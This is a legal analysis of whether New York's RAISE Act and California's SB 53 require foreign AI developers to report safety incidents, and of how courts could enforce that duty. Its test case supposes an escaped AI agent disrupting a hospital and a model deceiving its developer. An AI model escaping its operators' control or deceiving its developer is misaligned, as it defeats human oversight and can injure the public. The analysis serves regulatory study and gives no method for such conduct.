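A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. For a publicly traded developer, the threshold is 50%. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially.

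For incidents abroad, the contacts may be the most useful item, because the office would know whom to ask if it heard a rumour about a foreign developer that had registered. The statutory list does not include the developer's models, where it trained them or their links to New York, although the office can require information beyond the list.

A developer that fails to file, or fails to correct false information, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. A developer that stayed unregistered for all of 2027 would owe $365,000, plus its unpaid share of costs. The fine is about 0.07% of $500 million, the revenue threshold for a large developer, so it alone is unlikely to deter one that wants to stay unknown.

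Government ownership can affect whether an AI company counts as a large developer, because its affiliates' revenues are included and an affiliate can be any person under common control. If one ministry controls both an AI company and an oil company, the oil company's revenues could make the AI company a large developer even if the AI company has no sales.

The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. A foreign company on that list has in effect acknowledged that at least one of its models has a link to New York. A company missing from the list might have no such link, might be ignoring the law, or might be a smaller frontier developer, which must report incidents but does not file a statement. On 12 November, two days after registration opened, Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026)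 noted that the portal was behind a login and that the state had not named any company that had registered.

### What the office could settle by rule

The office could settle many of the cases above by writing rules under section 1429. It could define "developed" so that writing training code in New York counts and fixing one bug from a hotel does not. It could specify that a model operates where the computers running it are. It could also require disclosure statements to list each model and its link to the state.

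The office could also use its power to add reporting requirements. A rule could require a developer to disclose a model's earlier incidents when it first offers that model in New York. The model would then have a link to the state, so the rule would fit within section 1425 without relying on a particular reading of "are". The office might even require reports of weight thefts that have not yet injured anyone. Developers would object that the legislature chose to require an injury, and the office would have a better case if it created a separate kind of report instead of trying to redefine a critical safety incident.

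The office could not write a rule that covers the model in the test case, because section 1425 limits everything in "this article", including the rulemaking power. The office also could not decide that a foreign ministry is a person. The legislature would have to amend the law to make either change, which the office can recommend in its annual reports.

The office is still being set up. Its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, was head of compliance at an AI security company, according to Spangler. Fingerlakes1.com's *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026) reported that technology and cybersecurity staff from the Department of Financial Services were already working on the act and that the state expected to hire more people. The department's acting superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, said the office was building a process to examine companies' safety frameworks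 and emerging risks. Hochul said at the time that she was considering further AI safety measures but announced no specific rule.

DWT's lawyers think the department may try to lead on AI as it has on cybersecurity, which it has regulated for almost a decade. Attorney General Letitia James announced a new AI enforcement unit on 17 November. EconoTimes reported that Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the attorney general's Economic Justice Division, will lead it and that the unit will also develop policy proposals.

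## California: a law that names no territory

SB 53 has no scope clause like New York's. It places the duty to report on "a frontier developer", and neither that duty nor the definition of "frontier developer" requires the developer to do business in California or to train or offer a model there.

Read literally, the act therefore covers the laboratory in the test case, wherever its servers are. The laboratory would have to tell Cal OES about Event B, and about Events A and C if they met the definition of a critical safety incident. The same duty would apply to every other frontier developer in the world. The act doesn't define "person" either, so it lacks New York's express limit to nongovernmental bodies. On a very literal reading, even a foreign army with a large enough model might have to report incidents to Cal OES.

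A California court would hesitate to accept any of this, because California courts presume that a statute does not govern events outside the state unless the legislature made clear that it does. This rule is known as the presumption against extraterritoriality. The dispute is over whether the presumption applies to a duty to file a report and, if it does, whether SB 53 overcomes it.

### The case for a worldwide duty

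California's legislators had already limited an earlier AI law to products that reach their residents. That law requires developers to publish information about their training data when they make a generative AI system "publicly available to Californians for use". The official summary of SB 53 opens by describing that law, so legislators had a model for a territorial condition but did not include one in SB 53.

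The legislature also ordered courts to construe SB 53 liberally "to effectuate its purposes". According to the legislature's findings, one purpose is to let the government respond when frontier models develop capabilities that may threaten the public. An AI agent that escapes in Asia can reach a California power company over the internet within seconds, so the location of an incident hardly matters if the aim is to warn the authorities.

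The act's treatment of internal use helps this argument a little, because a developer can owe a report without having any customers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the September staff analysis, explains that the most serious risks may emerge well before a developer deploys a model. But that explanation concerns when risks emerge rather than where, and the legislature may have been thinking only of companies in California that have not yet released a model.

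Some evidence suggests that legislators had foreign developers in mind. The September analysis lists R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, among its examples of frontier models. In the same document, trade groups complained that the revenue threshold would leave out small companies with powerful models, and gave DeepSeek as their example. That complaint would have made little sense if the bill already excluded every foreign company. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) treated DeepSeek's latest models as outside the act, but on the grounds that they had used too little computing power. People in California could already use DeepSeek's models, however. These examples therefore suggest that a foreign company with Californian users can be a frontier developer, but they don't show that a foreign company with no link to California must file reports there.

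### The presumption against extraterritoriality

The California Supreme Court set out the presumption in *North Alaska Salmon Co. v. Pillsbury* (1916), which Justice Baxter's opinion in *Diamond Multimedia Systems, Inc. v. Superior Court (Pass)* (1999) recounts. A California company's fisherman was injured in Alaska, and a California commission awarded him compensation. The court annulled the award. It held that a statute applies to events outside the state only if that intention is "clearly expressed or reasonably to be inferred" from the statute's language, purpose, subject matter or history. The court found no such intention in the workers' compensation act. Although the employer was Californian, the injury that would have triggered the right to compensation had happened in Alaska.

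*Diamond Multimedia* reached the opposite result because the alleged wrongdoing was local. Shareholders accused a San Jose computer hardware company and its executives of inflating the share price with false statements. California's securities law forbids market manipulation "in this state". The company argued that only people who had traded in California could sue. The court disagreed, five to two. The law regulated the manipulation, which had allegedly happened in California, so it didn't matter where the victims had bought their shares. Baxter added that courts had never used the presumption to stop an injured person from recovering for an "unlawful act or omission committed in California".

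Justice Brown, dissenting, quoted a letter in which the reporter for the committee that drafted the securities law acknowledged that "California cannot rule the United States". She also pointed to a failed 1996 ballot measure that would have repeated the prohibition without the words "in this state", and she saw the measure as an attempt to widen the law's territory. A lawyer arguing that SB 53 applies worldwide could cite that measure, since it suggests that drafters expect omitting such words to make a difference.

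The California Supreme Court's *Sullivan v. Oracle Corp* (2011) makes that argument harder to make. Three instructors who lived in Colorado and Arizona sued Oracle, a software company headquartered in California, for unpaid overtime. The court held that California's overtime law covered the full days and weeks they had worked in California, but it rejected their claim under California's unfair competition law for work in other states. Although that law broadly covers "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", the court applied the presumption "in full force" because neither the law's language nor its history showed an intention to regulate events outside California.

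The absence of a territorial clause gives little support to the worldwide reading of SB 53, because courts need the presumption against extraterritoriality precisely when a statute doesn't mention territory. The state would need other evidence that the legislature intended the law to apply abroad, and there is little. The legislature's findings describe AI's benefits "for Californians and the California economy" and praise the state's own companies and universities, but they don't mention foreign laboratories. The September analysis covers at length which developers the bill should apply to, in terms of their size and computing power, but it never discusses the bill's territorial reach.

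Other parts of SB 53 use the same definition of a frontier developer, and they would have strange results if the law applied worldwide. The laboratory in the test case would have to notify its safety staff of their whistleblower rights under California's Labor Code, even if none of them had ever been to California. A company that sold a model only in Japan would have to publish a transparency report under California law. The whistleblower chapter also allows an employee to seek an injunction in the superior court of any county where the violation occurred, or where the developer "resides or transacts business". These are California courts, so the legislature seems to have expected a developer to be in the state, or at least active in it. A court could give each duty its own territorial reach, and it might well read the labour provisions more narrowly than the duty to report. But it would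 be reluctant to read "a frontier developer" as "any frontier developer on earth" when that reading has these results elsewhere in the act.

The last argument for a narrow reading comes from the US Constitution. In *Sullivan*, the California Supreme Court explained that it would not choose an interpretation that raised serious constitutional questions if the words reasonably permitted another one. Fining a company that has no connection with California would raise such questions under the due process clause and perhaps the commerce clause. SB 53 has a severability clause, so the rest of the act would survive if a court struck down one application of it. That makes a broad reading less risky, but it doesn't give a court a reason to choose a reading that raises these questions.

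### Where does a failure to report happen?

The state's best reply is that the presumption does not apply. SB 53 requires the foreign laboratory to deliver a report to an office in California; it does not regulate how the laboratory trains its model or guards its weights. If no report arrives, the failure happens in California, just as a debt payable in Los Angeles goes unpaid in Los Angeles. *Diamond Multimedia* refers to omissions committed in California, and *Sullivan* offers some support too. Oracle had decided at its California headquarters that the instructors weren't entitled to overtime, but the court held that the failure to pay was unlawful, not the decision itself. The court left open whether the instructors might have won if their wages had been payable in California, which would have put the omission there.

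If that is right, the laboratory must report Event B, and the location of the hospital is irrelevant.

This argument would work for any law written as a duty to file something. California could order every restaurant in Naples to send its menu to an office in Sacramento, and under this argument a restaurant that didn't comply would have broken the law in California. The presumption would then limit only laws that don't require a filing. The fisherman's case is also hard to reconcile with the argument. He wanted a California commission to order a California company to pay him, but the court still treated the claim as one about Alaska because the underlying event happened there.

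A duty to report also requires the laboratory to investigate. It must establish that an incident has happened, find out whether anyone was hurt and, in Event C, judge whether the deception materially increased a catastrophic risk. Its engineers would do this work in the laboratory's home country, perhaps under local secrecy rules. The 15-day reporting limit therefore has some effect on how the laboratory investigates, even though the law doesn't prescribe a method.

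The closest precedent is *Ward v. United Airlines, Inc.*, a case about pay slips in which Justice Kruger (2020) wrote the opinion. Pilots and flight attendants who lived in California but worked mostly outside it wanted United, which is based in Illinois, to give them wage statements that met California's rules. Like SB 53, the wage statement law requires a disclosure and has no territorial clause. The workers argued that they lived and received their pay in California, so applying the law to them was an ordinary domestic matter. United replied that they worked elsewhere, so the presumption protected it.

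Kruger found some truth in both positions and concluded that the presumption could not settle the case alone. She thought it better to ask "what kinds of California connections will suffice" to trigger the particular law, and the answer could differ from one law to the next. The wage statement law was meant to help workers check that they had been paid correctly for their work, so its coverage depended on where they did that work. The law covers people who do most of their work in California. It also covers people who do not work mainly in any one state, if they do some work in California and have their base there. Receiving the statement at a California address was not enough.

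*Ward* weakens two of the arguments for a worldwide duty. The court construed the wage law liberally, as California courts must, to protect workers who would otherwise have had no state's protection, but it still required a real connection with California. The court also refused United an exemption that the legislature had not written, because the legislature had written other exemptions and must have left this one out on purpose. Yet it did not treat the missing territorial clause as a decision to cover everyone. It inferred the law's reach from the law's purpose and from the assumption that legislatures don't ordinarily want conflicts with other governments.

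Under SB 53, the equivalent of the airline work is probably developing, storing and running the model. The laboratory in the test case does all of that abroad. The state could answer that the two laws have different purposes. A pay slip is for the worker, whereas an incident report is for the government, so the connection that matters might be the danger to California. This is a serious argument, and the point on which a court could most easily decide that SB 53 does apply to the laboratory. Its weakness is that any frontier model that escapes anywhere is a small danger to California, so a test based on danger would exclude almost nothing and would bring back the worldwide duty.

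The narrow reading is therefore more likely. As a rough estimate, there is about a 10% chance that a California court would apply the duty to the laboratory in the test case. Some chance remains because a court may infer a wider reach from a statute's purpose and subject matter, and dangers from AI models cross borders more easily than wages or fishing injuries.

### Which links would be enough

Lawyers who advise companies on SB 53 tend to assume that it requires some link to California, though the act does not mention one. Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that the law is not expressly limited to developers based in California. The firm expects the state to apply it to companies that sell AI products there, as it applies other laws to businesses with "sufficient contacts with the state". Morrison Foerster (2025) addressed its advice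 to any company that "does business in California and develops foundation models". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, from a think tank on data policy, describes who is covered only by computing power and revenue. It also quotes Newsom's signing statement about AI policies "beyond our borders", but he was presenting the act as a blueprint for other governments, so the phrase is little evidence of who must obey it.

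Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page invites reports from "members of the public and frontier developers", using the act's own term. Cal OES could do little to narrow or widen that term by rule, because it lacks the New York office's general rulemaking power. Only the attorney general can sue for a fine, so a binding answer on the act's territorial reach would most likely come from a case the attorney general brings. A sensible attorney general would start with a developer that had some tie to the state.

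**A developer based in California.** A San Francisco company whose model injures someone in Lagos almost certainly has to report the injury. SB 53 is about how developers handle their models, and this company's staff in California would learn of the incident, assess it and decide whether to report it. Under *Diamond Multimedia*, California law can apply to conduct in the state even when the victim is elsewhere. The company might cite the fisherman's case, where a Californian employer was not enough to bring an Alaskan injury under California law, but here the conduct that SB 53 regulates would take place in California.

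When a foreign laboratory has an office in California, what its staff do there matters more than the office itself. If engineers in Palo Alto helped train the model or monitored it for signs of deception, part of the activity that SB 53 regulates took place in California, and the reporting duty probably applies. If the office only sells the company's phones, the link is weak. Similarly, United's service to numerous Californian airports did not by itself entitle all its Californian crew members to Californian wage statements.

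**Servers.** Training or running the model in a Californian data centre is a strong link, for the same reason. SB 53 mentions storage and, unlike New York's act, has no scope clause that leaves it out. Suppose the thief in Event A copies the weights from a backup in a San Jose data centre and later uses them to hurt someone in another country. The theft and the storage that made it possible both took place in California. Kruger describes a companion to the presumption, under which courts ordinarily apply a statute to conduct anywhere within the state's borders. The laboratory would more likely than not have to report the theft once it learned of the injury. If the thief had copied the weights from a server abroad, an untouched backup in San Jose would add very little to the case for reporting.

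If the laboratory sells access to the model from Event B to companies in Los Angeles, the duty to report probably applies even though the hospital is abroad. The laboratory chose to enter the California market, and Cal OES has an obvious reason to want to know that a model used there has escaped its operators' control elsewhere. A single free account opened from Oakland, against the laboratory's terms of service, would be a much weaker basis for applying the duty.

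The answer is less clear if the laboratory sells an older frontier model in Los Angeles and loses control of a newer one that it has never released. New York's clause applies to each model separately, but SB 53 imposes its duty on the developer, for incidents involving "one or more of its frontier models". Once a court accepted that the laboratory was a developer with enough of a link to California, those words would cover the unreleased model too. A court following *Ward* might instead require a connection between California and the model that failed. Either result is possible, and the question may matter more in practice than the test case, because a foreign company with some Californian customers and an unreleased model is much more common than a frontier laboratory with no American business.

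**A victim in California.** Suppose, finally, that the agent in Event B disrupts a hospital in Fresno instead of one abroad, and the laboratory has no other link to California. The place of the injury decided the fisherman's case, and here the injury that makes the event a critical safety incident happened in California. The laboratory would object that it acted only at home. The odds are still somewhat better than even that the duty applies, because the legislature most plainly wanted to hear about threats to people in California. In the original case, a Californian tourist among the foreign hospital's patients would not change the result, because *Ward* gave little weight to where the protected person lived. The two states' laws differ most when the patient is in the state, since the RAISE Act, on its more likely reading, would not cover a patient in Buffalo.

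## What courts and the Constitution allow against a foreign developer

A foreign developer may not report an incident even if SB 53 or the RAISE Act requires it to. The state then has to sue, show that the court has jurisdiction over the developer, defeat its constitutional objections and find money to collect. The developer could win at any of these stages.

### Fines

Only each state's attorney general can sue for failure to report, and only a large frontier developer can be fined. California's SB 53 sets the penalty by severity, up to $1 million per violation. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A large developer that hid two incidents from both states would risk at most $2 million in California and $4 million in New York. Neither act makes each day of delay a new violation, so waiting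 another year would not clearly raise the maximum.

The laboratory in the test case could owe a fine only if it and its affiliates earned enough revenue worldwide in the preceding year. If they earned $300 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027, the laboratory could conceal an incident in June 2027 without risking a fine under either act.

Other laws might give the state a remedy against a smaller developer, because both acts leave existing remedies in place. California's unfair competition law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop business practices that another statute makes unlawful, and a New York statute allows similar suits over repeated illegal acts in business. A developer would argue that the legislatures deliberately spared small companies. In California, a foreign developer would also cite *Sullivan*, which limited the reach of the unfair competition law.

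### Bringing the company to court

A lawsuit begins when the attorney general files a complaint and has it delivered to the company. If the company's country belongs to the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on delivering court papers abroad, the complaint usually goes through a government office there. That office can refuse if delivery would infringe the country's sovereignty. It might also argue that a suit for a fine is not a "civil or commercial" matter, the only kind the treaty covers.

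An American subsidiary can make it easier to deliver legal papers to a foreign parent. In *Volkswagenwerk AG v. Schlunk* (1988), an Illinois man delivered his complaint to Volkswagen's American subsidiary, which Illinois law treated as the German parent's agent. The US Supreme Court held that the Hague Service Convention did not apply because delivery was complete inside the United States. But delivering the papers does not by itself give the court power over the parent.

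That power is called personal jurisdiction, and the due process clause of the Fourteenth Amendment limits it. Courts distinguish between general and specific jurisdiction.

A court with general jurisdiction over a company can hear any claim against it, wherever the events happened. In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), 22 residents of Argentina sued the German carmaker in California, alleging that its Argentine subsidiary had helped security forces kidnap, torture and kill workers during the country's military dictatorship. They argued that California had jurisdiction because an American subsidiary sold Daimler's cars there. The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that a company is normally "at home" only where it is incorporated and where it has its main place of business, so even very large sales in another state do not create general jurisdiction. California and New York will therefore almost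 never have general jurisdiction over a foreign developer.

Specific jurisdiction covers only claims that "arise out of or relate to" what the defendant itself did in or toward the state. *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021) concerned crashes in Montana and Minnesota involving two cars that Ford had originally sold in other states and later owners had brought in. Ford argued that its business in Montana and Minnesota had not caused the crashes. The Supreme Court let both cases proceed because Ford advertised, sold and repaired the same models there, and that business was related closely enough to the claims. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017), the Supreme Court had refused to let people from other states sue a drug company in California over a drug they had neither bought nor taken there, even though the company sold a lot of it to Californians.

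*Briskin v. Shopify* (2025) applied specific jurisdiction to an online business. Brandon Briskin, a Californian, used his phone to buy clothes from a Californian shop. He alleged that Shopify, the Canadian company that processed the payment, had put tracking software on his phone and used his data without his consent. Shopify argued that it treated California like everywhere else. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled for Briskin, holding that a company can aim its conduct at California without singling the state out if it knowingly acts on a device there. California's attorney general would probably sue in state court, where *Briskin* is persuasive but not binding.

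California law lets its courts exercise jurisdiction over a foreign developer whenever the Constitution permits it. In New York, the attorney general must also show that the developer has one of the contacts with the state listed in a statute, such as doing business there, and that the claim arises from that contact.

### Three foreign laboratories

The laboratory in the test case has no contacts with either state, so it should get the lawsuit dismissed. California could argue that the laboratory harmed it by not sending a report to Cal OES, but on that reasoning a state could give its courts jurisdiction over anyone in the world by requiring a filing. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), the Supreme Court held that two gamblers' loss in Nevada, where they lived, did not by itself give that state jurisdiction over a police officer who had seized their cash in Georgia. Similarly, in *Pavlovich v.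 Superior Court* (2002), the California Supreme Court refused jurisdiction over a man in Texas who had helped publish code for copying DVDs, even though he knew that it could hurt California's film industry.

The result is probably the same if the escaped agent in Event B injures patients in Fresno instead of abroad. For the reasons given in the previous section, a California court would more likely than not read SB 53 to require a report of that incident. But the laboratory did not send the agent to California and was trying to keep it under control. Shopify, by contrast, allegedly put its software on Briskin's phone in the ordinary course of its business. The state would have a much better case if the laboratory had told the agent to search computers in California for weaknesses and then lost control of it.

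*Walden* also protects a laboratory if a thief runs its weights on a rented server in New York. The RAISE Act arguably covers the model because it is "operating" in the state, but the thief chose New York, and jurisdiction depends on the laboratory's own contacts with the state. A laboratory that publishes its weights is in a similar position if it only posted the files on a website that New Yorkers can read. It has deployed the model in New York under the act, but a court there may have no jurisdiction over it. The state would have a stronger case for jurisdiction if the laboratory also sold support contracts to New York companies.

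A laboratory with a Californian subsidiary is more likely to be subject to jurisdiction in California, but only if the subsidiary is involved with the model. If the subsidiary just sells the parent's phones, a claim about an AI incident doesn't relate to anything the parent did in California. The state could sue the subsidiary, which is at home in California if it has its headquarters there, but the subsidiary didn't train the model and owes no report. If the parent instead had the subsidiary's engineers in Palo Alto monitor the model for deception, and they saw Event C, a failure to report it relates directly to work the parent arranged in California. A court would probably have jurisdiction over the parent.

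The third laboratory has no office in either state but sells AI products there. If the model that caused an incident abroad is on sale to Californians, *Ford* and *Briskin* make jurisdiction likely, even though the laboratory sells the same product in fifty other countries. If the laboratory sells only an older model and loses control of an unreleased one, the result is uncertain. The two models might share code and training data, which would help the state, but in *Ford* the product that failed was a model the company sold in the state. If the laboratory sold only phones or video games there, those sales would not be enough for jurisdiction over a claim about a frontier model.

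Registering with the New York office probably doesn't make a foreign company subject to every lawsuit in New York. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern Railway* (2023), the Supreme Court allowed Pennsylvania to treat a company's registration to do business there as consent to general jurisdiction, but that consequence was explicit in Pennsylvania law. The RAISE Act's registration rules don't include consent to be sued, though a filing would be useful evidence of the company's link to the state.

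A company with no American assets may not bother to argue any of this. If it doesn't appear in court, the attorney general can ask for a default judgment, and the company can still object to the court's jurisdiction later, when the state tries to collect.

### How far a disclosure law can reach

Due process also limits which people and events a state's law can govern, whatever court hears the case. In *Allstate Insurance Co. v. Hague* (1981), the Supreme Court's main opinion required a state to have enough contacts with the dispute that applying its law is "neither arbitrary nor fundamentally unfair".

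Two federal appeals courts have disagreed over how this applies to laws that only demand information. Around 2000, Florida and California each required insurers doing business in the state to disclose policies that they or their foreign affiliates had sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. In *Gerling Global Reinsurance Corp. v. Gallagher* (2001), the Eleventh Circuit struck down Florida's reporting requirement because the German policies had no connection with Florida. In *Gerling Global Reinsurance Corp. v. Low* (2002), the Ninth Circuit rejected the same objection to California's law. It reasoned that California was asking companies in its own market for information and was not regulating the European policies.

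The Ninth Circuit's reasoning would support a duty to report a foreign incident when the developer sells its model in California. But the insurers in both cases did business in the state that required the information, so a laboratory with no business in California could win a challenge to the duty without disputing anything in *Low*.

### The Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states and with foreign countries. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against trade from elsewhere or burden it too heavily. Until recently, many lawyers also believed that a state law was almost always invalid if in practice it controlled business outside the state.

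The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that broad rule in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. The ban mostly affected farms elsewhere, since California buys almost all of its pork from other states. The court held that the earlier cases were about states favouring their own businesses, and California had applied the same rule to its own farmers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't favour local developers either, apart from small exceptions such as New York's for its own universities. A developer that sells its model in California therefore can't defeat SB 53 just because the law changes what its staff do abroad.

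But *Ross* did not give states unlimited reach. The pork law applied only to meat sold in California. The Court distinguished it from the Illinois takeover law in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), which could govern deals between people who had no connection with Illinois. A worldwide reading of SB 53 would look more like the Illinois law. But the laboratory in the test case might struggle to use the Commerce Clause, because it does no trade with the United States that California could burden. Due process is a more natural defence for a company that argues it has no connection with the state.

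A law that treats everyone alike can still fail the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a cantaloupe grower not to send its melons to a packing plant in California, which would have forced the grower to build a plant in Arizona for about $200,000. The Supreme Court struck down the order and explained that a burden on trade must not be "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". The pork producers lost in *Ross*, but six justices agreed that courts can still apply this test to laws that don't discriminate.

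Both AI laws should pass a test that weighs their burdens against their local benefits. Filling in a report's four items costs a large developer almost nothing compared with training a frontier model. Investigating an incident costs more, but a responsible developer would investigate anyway. The two laws don't conflict, because a developer that sends the same report to both states within 72 hours will normally meet both deadlines. Each state gets an early warning about a model that its residents use. That benefit is much smaller when nobody in the state uses the model, which is also when the duty to report is hardest to justify on other grounds.

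Foreign trade gets more protection than trade between states. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the Supreme Court struck down a Californian property tax on Japanese companies' shipping containers, which spent short periods in the state's ports and which Japan already taxed in full. The Court ruled that the tax created a risk of taxing the same property twice and could stop the federal government from "speaking with one voice" in foreign trade.

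A report is easier to defend than a tax on either ground. If two countries each tax the full value of a container, its owner is taxed twice, but one report can serve both countries. On the second ground, the most relevant case may be *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994). California calculated some companies' taxes from the worldwide income of their corporate groups, so Barclays, a British bank, had to supply figures on its worldwide operations. The bank objected to the cost, and foreign governments protested. The court upheld the tax, partly because Congress knew about the method and had not banned it. Barclays had operations in California, so the case helps the state against a foreign company that sells a model there, but not against one that doesn't.

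### Foreign affairs

A year after the Holocaust insurance law survived in *Low*, the Supreme Court struck it down on different grounds, by five votes to four, in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). The federal government had agreed with Germany that the German government and German companies would set up a fund of 10 billion marks, and that claims on unpaid insurance policies would go through a voluntary international commission. California was threatening insurers with the loss of their licences unless they disclosed the same policies. The majority held that this pressure conflicted with the president's policy of encouraging companies to cooperate voluntarily. The dissenters replied that no federal agreement had ruled out state disclosure laws.

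Under SB 53, as under that insurance law, California threatens a company with a penalty unless it discloses something that happened abroad. SB 53 may go further, since the insurance law covered only companies that did business in California.

The differences between SB 53 and the insurance law in *Garamendi* matter more than the similarities. The insurance law singled out European policies from 1920 to 1945 to help settle a historical wrong that was already the subject of diplomacy. SB 53 applies the same duty to developers everywhere and protects public safety, as states ordinarily do. Information collected under the insurance law went into a public registry, while incident reports under SB 53 are confidential. Most importantly, the Supreme Court struck down the insurance law because it conflicted with a specific federal policy toward other countries, whereas keeping AI regulation light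 at home is a domestic policy. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court also described *Garamendi* as part of a narrow line of cases about presidents settling claims with other countries.

A federal agreement with the laboratory's home country could change this. If both governments promised to exchange information about AI incidents only through a confidential national channel, a dispute over California's demand for the same information would be much closer to *Garamendi*. The laboratory would still have to show that the state report interfered with that channel.

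Courts in the Ninth Circuit don't always require such a conflict. In *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung AG* (2012), the appeals court struck down a California law that gave victims of the Armenian genocide more time to sue their insurers. The court held that California had no serious claim to be addressing a traditional state responsibility and was taking a position on a sensitive matter of foreign policy. SB 53 is safer on both points, but the attorney general could weaken its position by suing only companies from one country and criticising that country's government in press releases, because the law would then look like foreign policy.

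### Federal preemption

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, and by its own terms SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. As of December 2026, no federal statute has preempted either state's incident-reporting requirement.

The main attempts to override state AI laws so far have come from the executive branch, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Such an order can determine which lawsuits the Justice Department brings, but it doesn't cancel a state statute. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center,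 a civil liberties group, has argued that the president has no authority to cancel state laws.

The task force's work has not yet led to a court ruling on the question. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, but Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 before any court ruled. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law impliedly preempts laws like Colorado's where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. Even if courts accepted that theory, it would be hard to extend to a law requiring confidential reports of stolen or escaped models, because a company can send such a report without breaking any federal rule on what it tells consumers.

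Congress could override both duties. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* described a bipartisan draft that would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, is narrower but directly targets incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets of the bill's preemption clause. Obernolte's office presents the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

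The clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in incident reporting. SB 53's duty has applied since January 2026, so it may not count as new. "New" could mean later than the federal act, in which case both state laws would survive if Congress acted after 1 January 2027. It could also mean additional to the federal duties, in which case the clause would override both laws. The sponsors' list of targets supports the second reading, but it comes from a summary, which is weaker evidence than the text of the statute.

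Trahan has since changed her position. According to Broadband Breakfast, her revised outline of 19 November calls for "floor preemption", under which the federal act would override weaker state laws but not those that protect people more. The House will have a Democratic majority in January. Bills expire at the end of each Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs if it doesn't pass before then.

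A federal floor might not preserve the states' incident-reporting rules, because the federal bill is stricter in several ways. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts theft of model weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents even if nobody is hurt, so both states' definitions would be weaker. The bill also uses New York's 72-hour deadline, so California's deadline would be weaker. The states could keep their laws only by strengthening them or by persuading a court to compare the state and federal laws as a whole.

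In return, the bill would let a state attorney general opt in to receive the federal reports and sue over violations. Any frontier developer, not only a large one, could be fined up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately. A developer that filed a report 30 days late could therefore be fined up to $30 million, while SB 53 allows at most $1 million for one unreported incident.

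Jurisdiction over foreign companies would also be easier to establish. For federal claims, a federal court can sometimes consider a foreign company's contacts with the whole United States if no single state has jurisdiction. The Supreme Court also held in *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025) that the Fifth Amendment, which applies to the federal government, does not limit jurisdiction in the same way as the Fourteenth. But the bill covers only entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". In American statutes, foreign commerce normally means trade between the United States and other countries, so the laboratory in the test case would probably still owe no report.

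### Laboratories that governments own

The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, a federal law of 1976, protects foreign governments from most lawsuits in American courts. It also protects a company if a foreign government owns most of its shares, but the Supreme Court held in *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003) that the government must own them directly. If a ministry holds 60% of a laboratory's shares, the laboratory is presumptively immune. If the ministry instead owns a holding company that owns the laboratory, that ownership does not make the laboratory immune, although it might still qualify as an organ of the state.

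The most important exception to a foreign government's immunity is for commercial activity. The exception depends on the kind of activity, not its purpose, so a government that sells chatbot subscriptions is acting commercially even if it spends the profits on schools. If a state-owned laboratory sells its model in California and hides an incident involving it, California has a good argument that the exception applies. Training a model for an army's own use is harder to classify, because private companies also train models but only governments command armies.

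The state must show that activity entirely abroad had a "direct effect in the United States". In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), Argentina had delayed payment on bonds whose holders had chosen New York as the place of payment, and the Supreme Court held that the missing money was a direct effect there. California could argue that a missing report is also a direct effect, but the comparison is weak because Argentina had agreed to pay in New York if its creditors asked, while a foreign laboratory never agreed to send anything to Cal OES.

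A state-owned company may lack a jurisdictional defence that a private one has. In *CC/Devas (Mauritius) Ltd. v. Antrix Corp.* (2025), which involved a company owned by India, the Supreme Court held that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act does not require the contacts with the United States that courts usually look for. The Court did not decide whether the Constitution requires them.

### Collecting the money

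Courts commonly refuse to collect another government's fines. Chief Justice John Marshall stated the rule in *The Antelope* (1825): "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". A fine is a punishment, so a court that collected one for a foreign government would be helping that government use its power to punish on the court's own territory. Judges would also have to decide which foreign policies deserved their help, a choice they prefer to leave to diplomats.

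The usual test for a penalty comes from *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892) and is whether the money punishes a wrong against the public or compensates someone who was harmed. Fines under SB 53 and the RAISE Act go to the state and depend on how severe the violation was, not on anybody's losses, so most foreign courts would call them penalties. Foreign courts may be more willing to enforce a claim for compensation. In *United States v. Ivey* (1996), Ontario's appeal court enforced an American judgment for the cost of cleaning up a polluted site because the judgment reimbursed the government for money it had spent.

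California and New York also apply this rule. Their statutes on recognising foreign money judgments exclude fines and other penalties.

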